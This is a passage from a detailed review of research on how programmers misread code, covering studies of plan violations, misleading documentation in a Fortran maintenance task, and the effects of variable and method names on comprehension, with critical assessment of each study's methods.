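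The odds of making this mistake rose by a factor of 1.44 with each year of Python experience. Hansen and colleagues' figures imply about a 12% chance of the error for someone new to Python and 36% for someone with four years' experience. They suggest adding a discourse rule that later computations should follow from earlier ones. A programmer who has read a lot of code knows that people rarely filter a list and then ignore the result.

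This is the best evidence in the experiment that experience can make readers less accurate, but it rests on one error in one program. Hansen and colleagues tested for effects of experience in ten programs and on several measures, so one effect could have reached significance by chance. (The text gives the threshold as 0.5, presumably a misprint for 0.05, since the results table marks the effect as significant.) Both versions of `between` also broke the same expectation. The researchers predicted that the error would disappear if the program compared the lists before filtering them, but they didn't test this.

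In `overload`, experience affected how long programmers took but not how accurate they were. One version used `+` to add numbers twice and then to join the text strings `"5"` and `"3"`, giving `53`. This version slowed experienced programmers more than inexperienced ones, but people did not score significantly worse on it than on the other versions. As with the square roots, the delay may mean that experienced readers noticed that `+` had changed meaning and adjusted.

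### A misleading function name in plain sight

The `scope` program is the closest of the ten to a test of misleading names. Here is one version in current Python:

```python
def add_1(num):
    num = num + 1

def twice(num):
    num = num * 2

added = 4
add_1(added)
twice(added)
add_1(added)
twice(added)
print(added)
```

The program prints 4, although the function names imply that `added` should change from 4 to 5, 10, 11 and finally 22. Each function changes only its own variable, `num`, and returns nothing, so `added` never changes. The four calls have no effect, which breaks the discourse rule against including code that has no use.

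Around half of the participants got this wrong. Hansen and colleagues attributed the error to a strong expectation that the functions would do what their names implied. That is plausible, but someone who misunderstood how Python passes numbers to functions would also answer 22, whatever the names were. A version with functions called `f` and `g` would have distinguished between these explanations. Participants with more Python experience were less likely to make the error, perhaps because they had seen similar code before.

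Experience did not lower scores on `initvar` either, the program most like Soloway's averaging problem. It multiplies the numbers from 1 to 4 and then adds them up, and some versions start the sum at 1 instead of 0. Hansen and colleagues had expected experienced programmers to overlook this and give the usual total. People scored lowest on the conventional version, probably because one of the other versions only required multiplying by zero, which is easier.

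The difference between the tasks probably matters. Someone predicting the output has to begin with the starting value shown on the screen, while someone filling in a missing starting value has to infer it from the rest of the program and can answer from habit. A programmer skimming a file for something else doesn't have to do either, and none of these experiments measured how often such a reader would miss an odd starting value.

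### A case where novices beat experts

Beth Adelson found a clearer reversal in 1984 without using misleading code. As Davies describes the experiment, programmers studied a flowchart, then a program, and then answered a question. The flowchart showed either what the program did or how it worked, and the question was also about one or the other. For a program that drew a rectangular field, participants might have to say whether the field was wider than it was long, or which border the program filled in first.

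In a study by Adelson, described in *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015), experts did better than novices when the flowchart and the question were both about what a program did or both about how it worked. But novices could beat experts when the flowchart described what the program did and the question was about how it worked. Each group had 42 people, and the "experts" were teaching assistants. Adelson's explanation was that experts had learned to concentrate on what a program accomplishes, because this is usually more useful than the details.

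A docstring or a descriptive function name also describes a result without giving the method. If it affects readers as the flowchart did, an expert who has read it may pay less attention to the steps in the code, where any contradiction with the description would appear. Adelson's descriptions were accurate, though, so the experiment didn't test whether experts would believe false ones.

### Odd programs and reasonable guesses

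People may have done badly in Soloway and Ehrlich's experiments simply because the programs were strange and therefore harder. Few programmers would start a total at -99999, which Soloway and colleagues themselves called a "very curious construction". They argue, however, that the unconventional code should be easier by standard measures of complexity. The unconventional averaging program is shorter than the conventional one and has fewer nested structures.

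That reply addresses the programs' length but not how much reasoning they require. To arrive at `Count := -1`, a reader must work out that the loop counts one item too many, while `Count := 0` needs no such calculation. Experts also have little room to outperform novices if nearly everyone finds an unconventional program too hard. This could explain some of the experts' missing advantage in the 1984 experiment, even if their expectations didn't mislead them. It doesn't explain why they so often gave the conventional answer.

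The task also encouraged guessing. Soloway and Ehrlich deliberately didn't tell participants what the program was for, so that they would draw on their experience of earlier programs. The instructions asked for the line that, in their opinion, completed the program most reasonably. When almost every counter starts at 0, `Count := 0` is a sensible guess. Soloway and Ehrlich argued that people without plans would give arbitrary answers that varied widely, and reported that novices' answers did vary while advanced programmers' answers were fairly consistent. This is good evidence that experienced programmers share expectations, but weaker evidence that they would misread `Count := -1` if they saw it.

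### Knowledge of plans, or the effect of training

Davies's more fundamental objection is that Soloway's group used plans both to explain expertise and to measure it, with no independent test of who was an expert. The theory also treats plans as general knowledge that applies in any programming language, but the experiments used only Pascal or similar languages. Gilmore and Green (1988) highlighted the lines belonging to each plan in colour, which helped Pascal programmers find faults but did not help BASIC programmers.

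Davies repeated this with two groups of BASIC programmers, only one of which had training in program design. The trained group did benefit from the highlighting. They were also better at finding faults in plans but apparently worse at finding others, so the groups' overall success rates were similar, at 56% and 54%. In another experiment, Davies followed two groups of 24 first-year students for five months while one group took a design course. Before the course, the groups recalled similar numbers of critical lines from a BASIC version of the averaging program. Afterwards, the trained group recalled more, but both groups did equally well on a separate debugging test. Students chose whether to take the course, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

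Pennington's later experiments raise doubts about whether plans organise a reader's memory. Programmers recognised a line more quickly after seeing another from the same control structure, such as a loop, than after one from the same plan. The program's function became more prominent only after they had modified the program.

These findings weaken the claim that plans are what make someone an expert. They matter less for explaining why readers make mistakes, because a habit of starting counters at 0 would produce the same wrong answers as a plan stored in memory. However, Davies's results suggest that training shapes which faults readers look for, and that programmers who get better at seeing plans may pay less attention to everything else.

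### Whether experts notice a broken rule

Davies also tested whether programmers can tell when code breaks a plan or discourse rule. Novices, intermediates and experts saw an incomplete program and ranked several fragments by how well they completed it. Some fragments followed the convention and others broke it. Experts and intermediates detected plan violations about equally often, but experts were faster.

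Experts can therefore recognise violations of convention, so their failures on unconventional programs must have another cause. In Davies's task, however, participants had both the conventional and unconventional fragments on the page and were asked to compare them. A programmer reading `LeastLetter = 'a'` in an ordinary file sees only that version and has no particular reason to imagine the other.

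## Maintenance programmers who guessed from accurate documentation

Programmers can also misread code whose names and documentation are accurate. Letovsky and Soloway saw this in a 1986 study in which they videotaped six professionals adding a feature to a program. Four were experts with three to 20 years of professional experience, and two were juniors with less than three.

The program was a small database of names, addresses and phone numbers, written in about 300 lines of Fortran and divided into 15 routines (named sections of code that other parts of the program can call). The programmers also had an overview of the program, a description of each routine and its variables, a chart of which routines called which, a description of the database file and a sample session. Some of them said the documentation was better than usual.

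Their task was to add a command that restores a record the user had deleted earlier in the same session. As they worked, they explained aloud what they were looking at and why, and an interviewer prompted them when they fell silent. Three of the six finished within the 90 minutes allowed.

### A counter that should have gone down

One programmer wrote the new `RESTORE` routine by adapting the existing `DELETE` routine, which contained a line the programmer didn't understand:

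```fortran
NCHNGE = NCHNGE + 1
```

The documentation described `NCHNGE` as the number of changes made to the database during the current session. "Is restoring a record a change? I guess so," the programmer said, and copied the line unchanged into `RESTORE`.

The description was correct, but it left out what the program used the number for. The program worked on a copy of the database in memory. At the end of a session, the main routine used `NCHNGE` to decide whether to write that copy back to the file:

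```fortran
IF (NCHNGE .NE. 0) CALL PUTDB(...)
```

In Fortran, `.NE.` means "not equal to", and `PUTDB` is the routine that writes the file. The program therefore skips the writing if `NCHNGE` is zero. Restoring a record undoes a deletion, so `RESTORE` should have subtracted one. Here is what happens if a user deletes a record, restores it and quits:

| Step | `NCHNGE` if `RESTORE` subtracts 1 | `NCHNGE` if `RESTORE` adds 1 |
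|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 0 | 0 |
| Delete the record | 1 | 1 |
| Restore the record | 0 | 2 |
| Quit | File left alone | File rewritten |

The programmer's version would rewrite a file that was already up to date. This wastes time but doesn't damage the data.

The programmer could reasonably conclude from the documentation that restoring a record was a change. The correct code would have made the description slightly wrong, because `NCHNGE` would have returned to zero after two changes that cancelled out. Letovsky and Soloway thought the programmer would have made the right decision after seeing the line that tests `NCHNGE`, but that line was in the main routine and the programmer was looking at `DELETE`. They use the term "delocalized plan" for lines that together achieve one goal but are scattered through the program.

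### A pointer set to zero

The second error concerned two lines in `DELETE`, which marked a record as deleted without physically removing it:

```fortran
STATUS(IREC) = "deleted"
IREC = 0
```

According to the documentation, `IREC` held the position of the current record, or 0 if there was none. One experienced programmer immediately used this to explain the second line, reasoning that the record was being deleted, so `IREC` should show that it no longer existed.

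The line was really there because of a shortcut in another part of the program. When a user gave a command, the search routine first checked whether the record from the previous command had the right name. If it did, the routine reused that record's position and skipped the search. After a deletion, the shortcut would have taken the next command straight to a deleted record, so `DELETE` set `IREC` to 0 to switch it off.

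This made sense as long as no command needed a deleted record, but `RESTORE` does. If a user deletes a record by mistake and restores it straight away, the program has just handled the record and could reuse its position. The programmer didn't know that `IREC = 0` prevented this, so the modified program searched the database unnecessarily. It would still find the right record, but more slowly.

Four of the six programmers visibly reacted to `IREC = 0`, for example by scratching their heads. One was so confused that they traced the value through the program until they found out what the line did. The more experienced programmer had a plausible explanation from the documentation and stopped there. Confusion was more useful than a plausible explanation in this case, though this compares only two people.

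### Role and goal

Letovsky and Soloway explain the first error by distinguishing a variable's role from its goal. The role is what information the variable holds, and the goal is why the program keeps it. The documentation gave only the role of `NCHNGE`, which was to hold the number of changes. They recommended adding its goal, which was to determine at the end of a session whether the file needed updating, and believed this would have prevented the error.

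Documenting the goal of `IREC` would not have prevented the second error, because that goal, giving access to the current record, doesn't explain why `DELETE` set `IREC` to 0. Letovsky and Soloway distinguish normal from non-normal updates. A normal update keeps a variable's value consistent with its role, as when the program adds one to `NCHNGE` after a change. Setting `IREC` to 0 was non-normal, because the program did it to affect the next search. They advised programmers to put a comment beside each non-normal update, in this case explaining that the line stops the search routine from reusing the record. Normal updates need no comment, because readers can work them out from the variable's role and goal.

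They also considered a stricter approach, in which programmers write a proof of correctness alongside the code so that readers don't have to assume anything. They objected that such a proof would show that `IREC` is now 0, which is obvious from the line itself, but not why it is 0.

The programmers also missed code that the program didn't need. None of those who studied the search shortcut in detail saw that one of its lines set `IREC` to the value it already had. No one noticed that the program checked the database for excess records when loading it, although another routine already prevented users from adding too many. (Some programmers would keep this check in case something else had altered the file.) Letovsky and Soloway concluded that readers tend to assume every piece of code does something essential, and that maintainers therefore add code but seldom remove any.

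They believed that programmers are most likely to leave an assumption unchecked when it seems plausible, would take a lot of effort to check, and doesn't seem important. The two errors fit this fairly well. Both assumptions were plausible, checking either one meant searching other routines, and the mistakes only made the program do extra work.

### How much six programmers can show

Letovsky and Soloway describe each of these errors in one programmer, so we can't infer from their study how common such errors are. They acknowledge that a group this small may be unusual and that spoken remarks are hard to quantify. Silence is also hard to interpret. The two programmers who read past `IREC = 0` without comment may have understood it, ignored it or been confused by it.

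Thinking aloud may also change how people read. A programmer who has to keep talking might invent a reason for a line they would otherwise have left unexplained. However, the errors were in the code the programmers wrote, so only the explanation of why they made them depends on their remarks. That explanation is most convincing for `NCHNGE`, because the programmer read the description, guessed aloud and then copied the line.

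In *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code*, Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues observed students and professionals working out by hand what confusing code would do. They found that people could get the right answer without understanding the code, and that a wrong answer didn't always mean they had misunderstood it.

A more serious limitation is that all six programmers had the same documentation. Without a group whose documentation included the goals, the study can't show that leaving out the goals caused the errors.

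*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested incomplete comments more directly in a controlled experiment. 86 Python programmers read short functions, each with an assertion, and judged whether the assertion was correct for the function. An assertion is a line that stops the program if a stated condition is false. Some assertions had a comment that was true but incomplete. For example, an assertion might check that a list was sorted and contained no repeats, while its comment mentioned only the sorting.

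Programmers judged 54.3% of assertions correctly when the comment was incomplete and 62.7% when there was no comment, a difference Kaufman and Murali treat as anecdotal. But programmers did significantly worse with incomplete comments than with complete ones, and they were more confident with an incomplete comment than with none (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). The confidence result is more convincing, because the accuracy result was fairly close to the significance threshold and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

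The incomplete comments in this experiment left out part of what the code did, while Letovsky and Soloway's documentation left out why the program did it. The experiment therefore supports their general point about incomplete descriptions but doesn't test their advice to document goals. In a follow-up, ten more programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. In 31 of the 50 cases, they started with the function's docstring or the comment and then checked their understanding against the code.

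### Which parts of a program experts read

The `NCHNGE` error happened because a programmer didn't read the main routine. In *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension*, Koenemann and Robertson measured how much of a program experts read before changing it. Their 12 participants, who had been programming for an average of 7.6 years, each made one of four changes to a 636-line Pascal text formatter, such as adding boldface or centring the footers. The code had no comments, but participants could ask for a separate description of each procedure and function. They saw one piece of code or documentation at a time, so the researchers could record exactly what each participant requested.

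On average, the experts looked at a fifth of the procedures and functions, which contained less than a third of the program's lines. Nobody studied more than about half of the code, and one person studied only a tenth. The average expert never came across 24% of the procedures and functions, even as names in a chart or in other code.

The programmers chose what to read by how relevant it seemed, concentrating on code that they had to change or wanted to copy. They looked less often and in less detail at code that interacted with it, and they used the main program and the charts mostly to find where to look next. About a quarter of the procedures and functions were never opened. Most of these were simple and had self-explanatory names, such as `max`, but some were complex and important to the program.

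Names strongly influenced these choices. After finding a procedure called `putfoot`, which printed the footer, participants correctly guessed that there would be one called `puthead`. One explained that "you like to believe other programmers are rational". The guess saved time, but a reader who relies on such guesses will also skip a procedure that does something its name doesn't suggest.

Even when the experts read line by line, they rarely simulated the code's execution in their heads. Koenemann and Robertson found only two instances of intensive simulation across all four tasks.

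The participants were also reluctant to use the documentation. They consulted an average of 3.8 of the 40 descriptions, often because they had failed to understand the code. One person stopped using the descriptions after finding one that was misleading. The programmers in Letovsky and Soloway's study trusted the documentation too much, but the one who misunderstood `NCHNGE` also turned to it only after failing to understand a line. If readers consult a description only when they are stuck, they may be especially willing to accept the first explanation that fits.

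Most participants did well despite reading so little, although they missed some interactions between distant parts of the program. Koenemann and Robertson expected that most of these mistakes would have become obvious if participants had been able to run their modified programs. The two errors in the 1986 study would have been harder to catch this way, because the restored record would have appeared in the right place, with no obvious sign of the extra work.

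The 12 participants were split across four tasks, so only three people worked on each. The procedure may also have discouraged wider reading. Participants said they had worked in their normal way, but complained that they could see only one item at a time and that switching took too much effort.

### When reading more helps

In the database study by Littman and colleagues that Storey describes, programmers who read the code selectively did worse than those who read it systematically. *Mental models and software maintenance* (Letovsky, Pinto and colleagues, 1987) reports that only the systematic readers made successful changes. None of Koenemann and Robertson's participants tried to understand the whole program, which the researchers attributed to the program's greater size.

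Size can't be the whole explanation, because professionals in another experiment opened a larger share of a slightly larger program. In *Direction and Scope of Comprehension-Related Activities by Procedural and Object-Oriented Programmers*, Corritore and Wiedenbeck gave 30 professionals an airline database of about 800 lines. They report that those using C opened 40% of its functions, twice the proportion in Koenemann and Robertson's study. But participants had 30 minutes to study the program before changing anything, and they returned about a week later to make two more changes. The researchers also recorded only which files people opened, not what they read in them.

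All these programs are small by von Mayrhauser and Vans's limit of 900 lines. Nobody can read every line of a much larger program before making a routine change. In *How Effective Developers Investigate Source Code*, Robillard, Coelho and Murphy asked five developers to change a text editor of about 65,000 lines so that users could switch off its autosave feature. The researchers recorded the developers' screens instead of asking them to think aloud.

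The two most successful developers finished the change in about half the time allowed. They searched for specific information, followed references from one piece of code to another, and wrote a detailed plan before changing anything, though they didn't read the whole program either. The two who failed relied more on scrolling, browsing and guesswork. They were also the least experienced, so their reading habits may not have been the only reason they failed.

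One of the programmers scrolled to the method that was key to the task and paused with the word "Autosave" visible on the screen, but showed no sign of noticing it. Robillard and colleagues hypothesize that developers discover relevant code only when they are deliberately looking for it. If they are right, an accurate but incomplete description can do harm by leaving the reader with nothing to look for.

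## Production Java methods read with and without their variable names

A variable's name is even shorter than a comment, and it too can give a reader nothing to look for, or the wrong thing. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (2017), Avidan and Feitelson studied how much readers depend on these names by removing them. They asked nine professional developers to explain six Java methods, which are functions that belong to a class. The methods came from three widely used libraries (Apache Commons, Google Guava and the Spring Framework) and all worked on arrays or text, so readers needed no specialist knowledge.

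Nobody saw a method's real name or its comments. For each method, one group saw the original variable names from the start. The other group first saw the variables renamed to `a`, `b`, `c` and so on, as researchers now also do to test language models. Once a reader had explained this version, or after ten minutes, the experimenter revealed the original names of either the parameters, which receive the method's inputs, or the local variables, which exist only inside it. The remaining names followed in a third stage. Most of the developers read some methods with the original names from the start and others with the letters first.

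The developers thought aloud and could use pen and paper, but they couldn't run the code. The experimenter timed how long they took to reach a correct explanation and never told them whether they were right.

| Method | What it does | Original names | Letters first |
|---|---|---|---|
| `reverse` | Reverses part of an array | 2.5–8 min | 7–19 min |
| `indexOfAny` | Finds where any of several strings first appears | 2–7 min | 12.5–22 min |
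| `substringsBetween` | Extracts the text between pairs of tags | 6–15 min | 15–18 min |
| `repeat` | Repeats a string | 3.5–6.5 min | 5–11 min |
| `replaceChars` | Replaces individual characters | 4.5–10 min; two of four wrong | 8–12 min; all right |
| `abbreviateMiddle` | Shortens text by replacing its middle | One of four wrong, one gave up after 21 min | Similar times; all right |

Readers understood the first three methods significantly faster with the original names, but part of the difference came from the procedure. In `reverse` and `indexOfAny`, everyone who began with letters in place of names needed the parameter names to reach the right answer, and they couldn't see those names until they had offered an explanation or used up their ten minutes. This delay also affects the results in Shape of Code's *Experimental method for measuring benefits of identifier naming*, an independent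 analysis of the raw data. It estimates that readers who began with letters took 268 seconds longer on average if they saw the parameter names first, and 342 seconds longer if they saw the local variable names first.

### A "-1" that readers overlooked

The benefit of a good name is easiest to see in `reverse`. The version with letters contained this line:

```java
int e = Math.min(a.length, c) - 1;
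```

Here `e` is the last position the method will swap, and `c` is the end of the range to reverse. The `- 1` means the range stops just before `c`. If the range starts at 1 and `c` is 4, the method reverses the items at positions 1, 2 and 3 and leaves position 4 alone.

All the readers who began with letters in place of variable names missed this until they learned that `c` was originally named `endIndexExclusive`. One had noticed the `- 1` from the start but "did not treat it right". The word "exclusive" gave them a reason to recheck a detail they had passed over.

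These readers correctly described the method as a series of steps, but none of them said in their explanation that it reversed the array. *The Significance of Method Parameters and Local Variables as Beacons for Comprehension* (Avidan, 2016) lists the names they suggested for it. One was `reverseRange`, but others, such as `iterativeSwap` and `swapRange`, describe only the mechanism.

In `indexOfAny`, three dots after a parameter's type mean that the method accepts any number of strings to search for. Two of the four people who first read the method with single-letter names overlooked the dots, and the other two seemed to notice them but still treated the parameter as one string. Avidan and Feitelson suggest that the name `b` gave the impression of a single object, while the original name, `searchStrs`, is plural. If so, even a single-letter name can mislead readers.

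Good names also let readers skip details. The `repeat` method calls a system function, `arraycopy`, to do the copying. Everyone who began with letters in place of names read that function's documentation. None of those with the original names did, and they seemed to pay little attention to the call. They still understood the method correctly, while some of those who had read the documentation were only 60% or 80% confident in their answers. Skipping the details saved time because the names had already given readers the right idea of what the method did.

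### How two readers misunderstood `replaceChars`

The names in `replaceChars` gave readers the wrong idea. Here is the method in Python, with the original parameter names but without its handling of missing values:

```python
def xxx(str, searchChars, replaceChars):
    buf = ""
    for ch in str:
        index = searchChars.find(ch)
        if index >= 0:
            if index < len(replaceChars):
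                buf += replaceChars[index]
        else:
            buf += ch
    return buf
```

Most programmers have used a search-and-replace function, which takes a text, a search term and a replacement. The method's three parameters seem to match these exactly. Three of the four readers who saw the original names said in the first few minutes that the parameters alone made the purpose fairly clear, and that they only needed to confirm that the method did a simple string replacement.

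In fact, the method treats `searchChars` as a list of separate characters. It goes through the text and looks for each character in that list. If a character is third in `searchChars`, the method replaces it with the third character of `replaceChars`, or deletes it if `replaceChars` has no third character. Characters that aren't in the list stay as they are.

The two interpretations often give similar results:

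| Text | `searchChars` | `replaceChars` | Simple string replacement | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| banana | a | o | bonono | bonono |
| banana | an | ou | bououa | bououo |
| banana | an | o | booa | booo |
| nab | an | ou | nab | uob |

In the second row, a simple replacement changes "an" to "ou" twice and leaves the final "a", because no "n" follows it. The real method changes every "a" to "o" and every "n" to "u". A reader who tried only the first row would not notice the difference.

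One of the three readers changed their mind after studying the code further. The other two did not, although everyone in the group took at least four and a half minutes. Avidan and Feitelson give two likely reasons. The developers were not native English speakers, to whom "chars" and "string" can seem like synonyms. The parameters were also of type `String`, which suggests that the method will use each one as a whole. Some participants proposed making them arrays of characters instead.

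The code itself may also have reassured them. A simple replacement would have to search for something, test whether it was there, add the replacement if it was and copy the original text if it wasn't. This method follows the same steps in the same order, but it looks for one character of `str` inside `searchChars`, where a simple replacement would look for `searchChars` inside `str`. A reader who already expects a search can easily take `searchChars.find(ch)` as confirmation without noticing that the search is reversed, and so, in Brooks's terms, bind every line to the wrong hypothesis.

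Everyone who began with letters instead of names got `replaceChars` right, but only after seeing the first set of names, either the parameters or the local variables. Those who saw the parameters first saw the same names that had misled the other group. But by then they had studied a loop that handled one character at a time, which probably made it harder to believe that the method searched for a whole string. If so, the names did the most harm when readers saw them before looking closely at the code.

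The real method name would probably not have helped. Avidan also ran a small online survey in which 11 developers described methods from only their headers, which included the method names. Of the nine who answered for `replaceChars`, eight described a simple string replacement. Their mistake is more excusable because they hadn't seen the code, but two readers in the experiment had the same mistaken first impression and kept it after reading the code.

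### An integer called `targetSting`

The sixth method, `abbreviateMiddle`, shortens a text to a given length by replacing its middle. Given "programming", the replacement "..." and a length of 7, it returns "pr...ng". Its parameters are `str`, `middle` and `length`, and its first calculation is:

```java
int targetSting = length - middle.length();
```

The variable's name, which misspells "string", suggests a piece of text, but the variable holds the number of characters the method will keep from the original text, which is 4 in this example. Avidan and Feitelson suggest `lengthToCopy` as a better name. A type that contradicts the name is one of the recurring conflicts between names and code that researchers call linguistic antipatterns.

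The parameter `length` caused trouble because its name is ambiguous rather than false. It could mean the length of the text, the replacement or the finished result, and only the last is correct. Readers asked what it was the length of, and this led them to various wrong ideas.

The method's purpose was also hard to grasp. Readers checked every line and still wondered why anyone would write it. This makes it difficult to say how much of the trouble came from the names, but the readers who began with letters in place of names all succeeded, even though the purpose was just as odd.

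### What nine developers can establish

Feitelson points out in *Considerations and Pitfalls for Reducing Threats to the Validity of Controlled Experiments* that all the mistakes came from readers who had the original names from the start. Avidan and Feitelson concluded that misleading names are worse than meaningless ones. The detailed account of `replaceChars` makes this believable for that method, but the numbers are too small to establish it in general.

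If four people also began with letters in `replaceChars`, and two of the eight readers would have made the mistake whatever names they saw, chance alone would put both in the group with the original names about one time in five. Avidan and Feitelson did not run a significance test on this method, because they considered the times meaningless when half of one group's answers were wrong.

The group that began with letters also had more chances to answer correctly. They explained each method up to three times, with new information at each stage, and the researchers accepted a correct answer at any stage. The other group saw everything at once, so no later stage could prompt them to reconsider. The procedure could therefore explain some of the two readers' persistence. A fairer comparison would add a third group that sees the original names throughout but is also asked to explain each method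 three times.

For `repeat`, the experiment could hardly have found a significant difference, because only three people in each group provided usable results. If names had no effect, the three fastest times would still all come from the original-names group one time in 20. So even if everyone in that group had been faster than everyone in the other, the result would only just have reached the usual 5% threshold, and would have missed it on a test that allowed for a difference in either direction.

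Avidan and Feitelson had not set out to find bad names, and were surprised that three of their six methods had problematic ones. They took this as a warning that such names are probably not uncommon. But the six methods are not a fair sample, because the researchers searched more than 200 classes and rejected methods whose purpose was easy to guess from beacons. This would have removed many of the methods with the clearest names, so the true proportion with problematic names could be well below half.

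Avidan and Feitelson recruited participants from one division of one Israeli company, and chose only men because earlier research suggested that men might understand single-letter abbreviations better than women. A replication with native English speakers would be especially useful, because one explanation for the error in `replaceChars` depends on how well readers distinguish two English words.

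The experiment shows that experienced developers can misread short, working code from a popular library because of names its authors presumably chose in good faith. It can't show how often this happens.

### Experiments with names chosen to be good

Other research mostly finds that meaningful names help. Gellenbeck and Cook (1991) found that both procedure and variable names act as beacons. In Crosby and colleagues' binary-search experiment, programmers rated how likely individual lines were to come from that algorithm. They rated `mid := (high + low) div 2` higher than `m := (x + y) div 2`, which does the same calculation. Advanced programmers rated the single-letter version lower than intermediate programmers did, possibly because they realised that any program might need to average two numbers.

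Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues, in *Effective Identifier Names for Comprehension and Memory*, report a much larger experiment. They showed 128 students and professionals up to 12 functions, half of them textbook algorithms and half production code. Each function had full-word names, abbreviations or single letters. Participants had one or two minutes to read a function and then described its purpose from memory. Two of the researchers scored the descriptions from 0 to 5:

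| Names in the function | Average score | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Full words | 3.91 | 3.68 |
| Abbreviations | 3.72 | 3.55 |
| Single letters | 3.10 | 3.07 |

Full words and abbreviations were both significantly better than single letters, but not significantly different from each other. The benefit varied between functions, and only three of the 12 showed a significant difference on their own. One of these found prime numbers, and its full-word version had an array called `isPrimeNumber`. For quicksort, a well-known sorting algorithm, single letters did no worse than the other versions. Lawrie and colleagues suggest that readers recognised quicksort from its structure alone.

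The single letters in Lawrie and colleagues' experiment were also less obscure than Avidan and Feitelson's. They were the first letters of the original words, so `isPrimeNumber` became `pn`. A reader who suspected that the function involved primes could find some support in `pn`, but none in a variable called `a`.

Hofmeister and colleagues (2017) measured speed instead of the quality of explanations. They asked 72 professional C# developers to find one defect in each of six 15-line functions, whose identifiers were words, abbreviations or arbitrary letters. Three defects were semantic and three were syntax errors. The developers could see only seven lines at a time and moved this window with the arrow keys, so the researchers knew roughly where each developer was looking.

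Developers found semantic defects a median of 21% faster when names were words than when they were letters, and 13% faster than when they were abbreviations. Letters and abbreviations did not differ. The style of name made no significant difference for syntax errors.

The way developers moved the window suggests why words helped. Each function began with a comment that described its purpose and explained the variables. When the names were letters, developers looking for semantic defects returned to this comment more often, presumably because they had forgotten what the letters stood for. They also took longer to read through the code the first time.

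The difference between words and abbreviations is less certain, because a mechanical rule produced most of the abbreviations. In one function it shortened "start" to `str`, which programmers normally use for a string, but the variable was an array of numbers. Feitelson uses this as an example of accidentally misleading code. Some of the delay may therefore have come from bad abbreviations rather than from abbreviation itself.

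Feitelson has a different objection to the experiment in *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve*, in which longer names helped Java developers find semantic defects. One of its programs called `lowercase` where it should have called `capitalize`. The program did not need a `lowercase` function and never called `capitalize`, so developers might have found the defect by noticing what was out of place.

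These results are compatible with the mistakes in `replaceChars`, because the experiments tested different kinds of names. Hofmeister and colleagues used names they had chosen to be expressive. Lawrie and colleagues kept the original names if those were full words, and otherwise chose names they considered particularly meaningful. Both teams therefore measured what readers gain from names that researchers think are good, whereas Avidan and Feitelson kept the names that the libraries' programmers had written.

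Hofmeister and colleagues also excluded anyone who failed to find a defect within three attempts. This gave them a clean measure of speed, but it removed the people whose results would have best shown whether names can make readers reach a wrong answer and stick with it.

Experience may reduce the benefit of good names, but the evidence is mixed. The *Extended Online Appendix* describes a 1994 study by Teasley in which nonsense variable names made it harder for novices to learn what a program was for but had no effect on experienced programmers. Lawrie and colleagues found that uninformative names did more harm to people less comfortable with the experiment's programming languages. However, the developers in Avidan and Feitelson's study had three to 20 years' experience and still relied heavily on names.

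### Why good programmers choose misleading names

A programmer who names a variable already knows what it is for, so almost any related word will seem clear to them. In *How Developers Choose Names*, Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues (2021) studied how much these choices vary by giving 234 students and professionals short programming scenarios and asking them to name variables, constants and functions. Many of the scenarios were in Hebrew, the native language of most participants, because people who read an English description tended to copy its words.

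For each question, the researchers estimated the chance that two developers would choose the same name by squaring the share of people who chose each name and adding the results. For example, if half choose one name and the rest divide equally between two others, the chance is 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25², or 37.5%. The median across 47 cases was 6.9%. The chance ranged from 2.5% for one question to 65% for a data structure representing a maze, which most people called `maze`.

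Feitelson and colleagues explain this variety with a model of three choices, which people may make without being aware of them. The programmer chooses which concepts to include, which word to use for each concept and how to arrange the words. One question asked people to name a constant for the maximum number of benefit points, 4, that a credit-card customer could earn in a month. Nearly everyone included the idea of a maximum, but only some mentioned the month. They also used different words for the points, such as benefits, treats and gifts. The 44 people who read the Hebrew description came up with 35 different names.

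The first choice seems to have caused the trouble in `replaceChars`. The name `searchChars` mentions searching and characters, but not that each character has its own replacement at the same position in the other string. Someone who had just written the loop would hardly need reminding of this. It is also easy for readers to leave out when naming the method. Two who began with letters and worked out what the method did still proposed `replace` and `replaceWith`, which would suit a simple string replacement equally well.

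In the survey, people usually understood the gist of other programmers' names. 98 of 100 agreed that `arrangeFilesByName(files)` would sort a list of files. But they often disagreed about the details. Given `pay(hours, rate)`, 49 people thought the function calculated a worker's pay, while 36 thought it transferred the money. Only one mentioned both possibilities. A programmer who made the wrong assumption could pay someone by accident or fail to pay them.

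The researchers deliberately made another name, `resize(factor)`, ambiguous. The method applied to an image. Most people said only that it resized the image, but about 30% said it enlarged the image and three people said it shrank the image. When they had to write the line that changed the image's width, 60% multiplied the old width by `factor`, while 22% set the new width to `factor`. For an image 800 pixels wide and a factor of 2, the first group's code would produce an image 1,600 pixels wide, and the second group's would produce one 2 pixels wide. Their general descriptions would not have revealed this disagreement.

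In a second survey, Feitelson and colleagues explained the three choices to 100 people before asking them to name things. Two judges who knew nothing about the experiment compared these names with names from the first survey. In the 950 comparisons where the judges agreed, they preferred the new name 67% of the time. The new names tended to include more concepts, but the instructions may have helped just by making people think for longer. The judges only said which name they preferred, so the result doesn't show that the new names would prevent misreadings of code.

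Feitelson and colleagues recommend that programmers who review each other's code check that they all understand its names the same way. The check has to include someone who hasn't yet worked out what the code does, because the author can't easily forget it. Avidan's survey suggests that even a brief check could be worthwhile, since asking nine developers about one header exposed the problem with `replaceChars`.

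## Method names that contradict the method, and their measured cost to readers

Readers have to work out what `replaceChars` does to discover that its names are misleading. Other bad names visibly conflict with the code. For example, the header of a method called `getMethodBodies` shows that it returns nothing. *A New Family of Software Antipatterns* (Arnaoudova, Di Penta and colleagues, 2013) presented the first catalogue of such conflicts, called linguistic antipatterns, and a tool that searches Java programs for them.

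To compile the catalogue in *Linguistic antipatterns*, Arnaoudova, Di Penta and Antoniol (2015) started with 100 random files from three open-source Java projects and looked for disagreements between the name, type, comment and code of each method or attribute (a variable that belongs to an object). They ended up with 17 kinds of conflict in six families. Three families cover methods that do more than, less than, or the opposite of what their names or comments suggest. The other three cover attributes whose contents differ from their names or comments in the same three ways.

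### Four conflicts from real programs

These examples, slightly simplified, come from the projects the researchers studied:

```java
// More than the name suggests
int isValid() {
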